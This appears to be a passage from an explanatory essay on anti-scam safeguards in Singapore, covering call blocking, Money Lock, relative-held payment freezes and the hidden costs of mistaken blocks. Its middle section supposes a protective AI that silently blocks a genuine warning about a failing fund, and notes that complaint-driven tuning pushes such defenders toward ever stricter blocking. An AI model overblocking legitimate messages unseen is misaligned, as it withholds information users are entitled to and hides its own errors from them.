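Many people in Singapore already choose to block calls or transfers in advance. More than 1.3 million phone subscribers block all overseas calls, and about 589,000 bank customers use Money Lock, which sets aside savings that nobody can transfer online. By June 2026 these customers had locked up close to S$49 billion, or about S$83,000 each. Neither block depends on judging whether anyone is manipulative, and users know what they are giving up. Someone who blocks overseas calls may miss one from a cousin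 in London, but can ask the cousin to message instead.

A user who can remove these blocks can also be persuaded to remove them. Money Lock works well against a thief who has stolen a password, but it offers less protection from a supposed fiancé who has had months to persuade the victim to unlock the money.

The trusted relative Lim describes would make a block the user has chosen harder to undo. A user could let a sister freeze large payments for up to 30 days, and couldn't revoke that power during a crisis. According to the endorsement account, the sister's freeze would carry out the user's own earlier decision, unlike a police order.

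Sun described a compromise in which police may decide against an order if the victim agrees to let a sibling monitor their transactions through a joint account. The sibling can advise against payments but has no special power to freeze them. The victim chooses this arrangement knowing that the alternative may be an order, so the choice is less free than one made years earlier.

### What wrong blocks cost

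Some harms of a wrong block are obvious to the person it affects. If police block a payment because they mistake a genuine fiancé for a scammer, a hospital bill may go unpaid and the couple may quarrel. The account holder knows what has happened and can appeal, even if the appeal is unlikely to succeed.

When a protective AI blocks a message, the user may never find out what they missed. Suppose a former employee of the user's brokerage warns them that a fund they own is hiding losses and urges them to sell today. The AI blocks the message because it comes from a stranger and presses for a quick decision. Three months later the fund collapses, and the user blames the market because they never saw the warning.

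This also distorts the defender's record. Users will usually notice the missing money and complain if it lets a scam through, but there may be no complaint if it blocks a true warning. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about missed scams and keep making the defender stricter. Telling senders about a block would help correct this, because an honest sender could then try another route, such as asking a mutual friend to pass on the warning, but a manipulator could do the same.

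People who are afraid of scams sometimes block too much themselves. In *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill*, the opposition MP He Ting Ru (2026) said that most people in Singapore know someone who refuses to answer calls from unknown numbers or has given up online banking. An unknown caller might be a hospital with test results or a bank's real fraud team. Major banks in Singapore now send an app notification at the start of a genuine call, so customers can check who is calling before answering.
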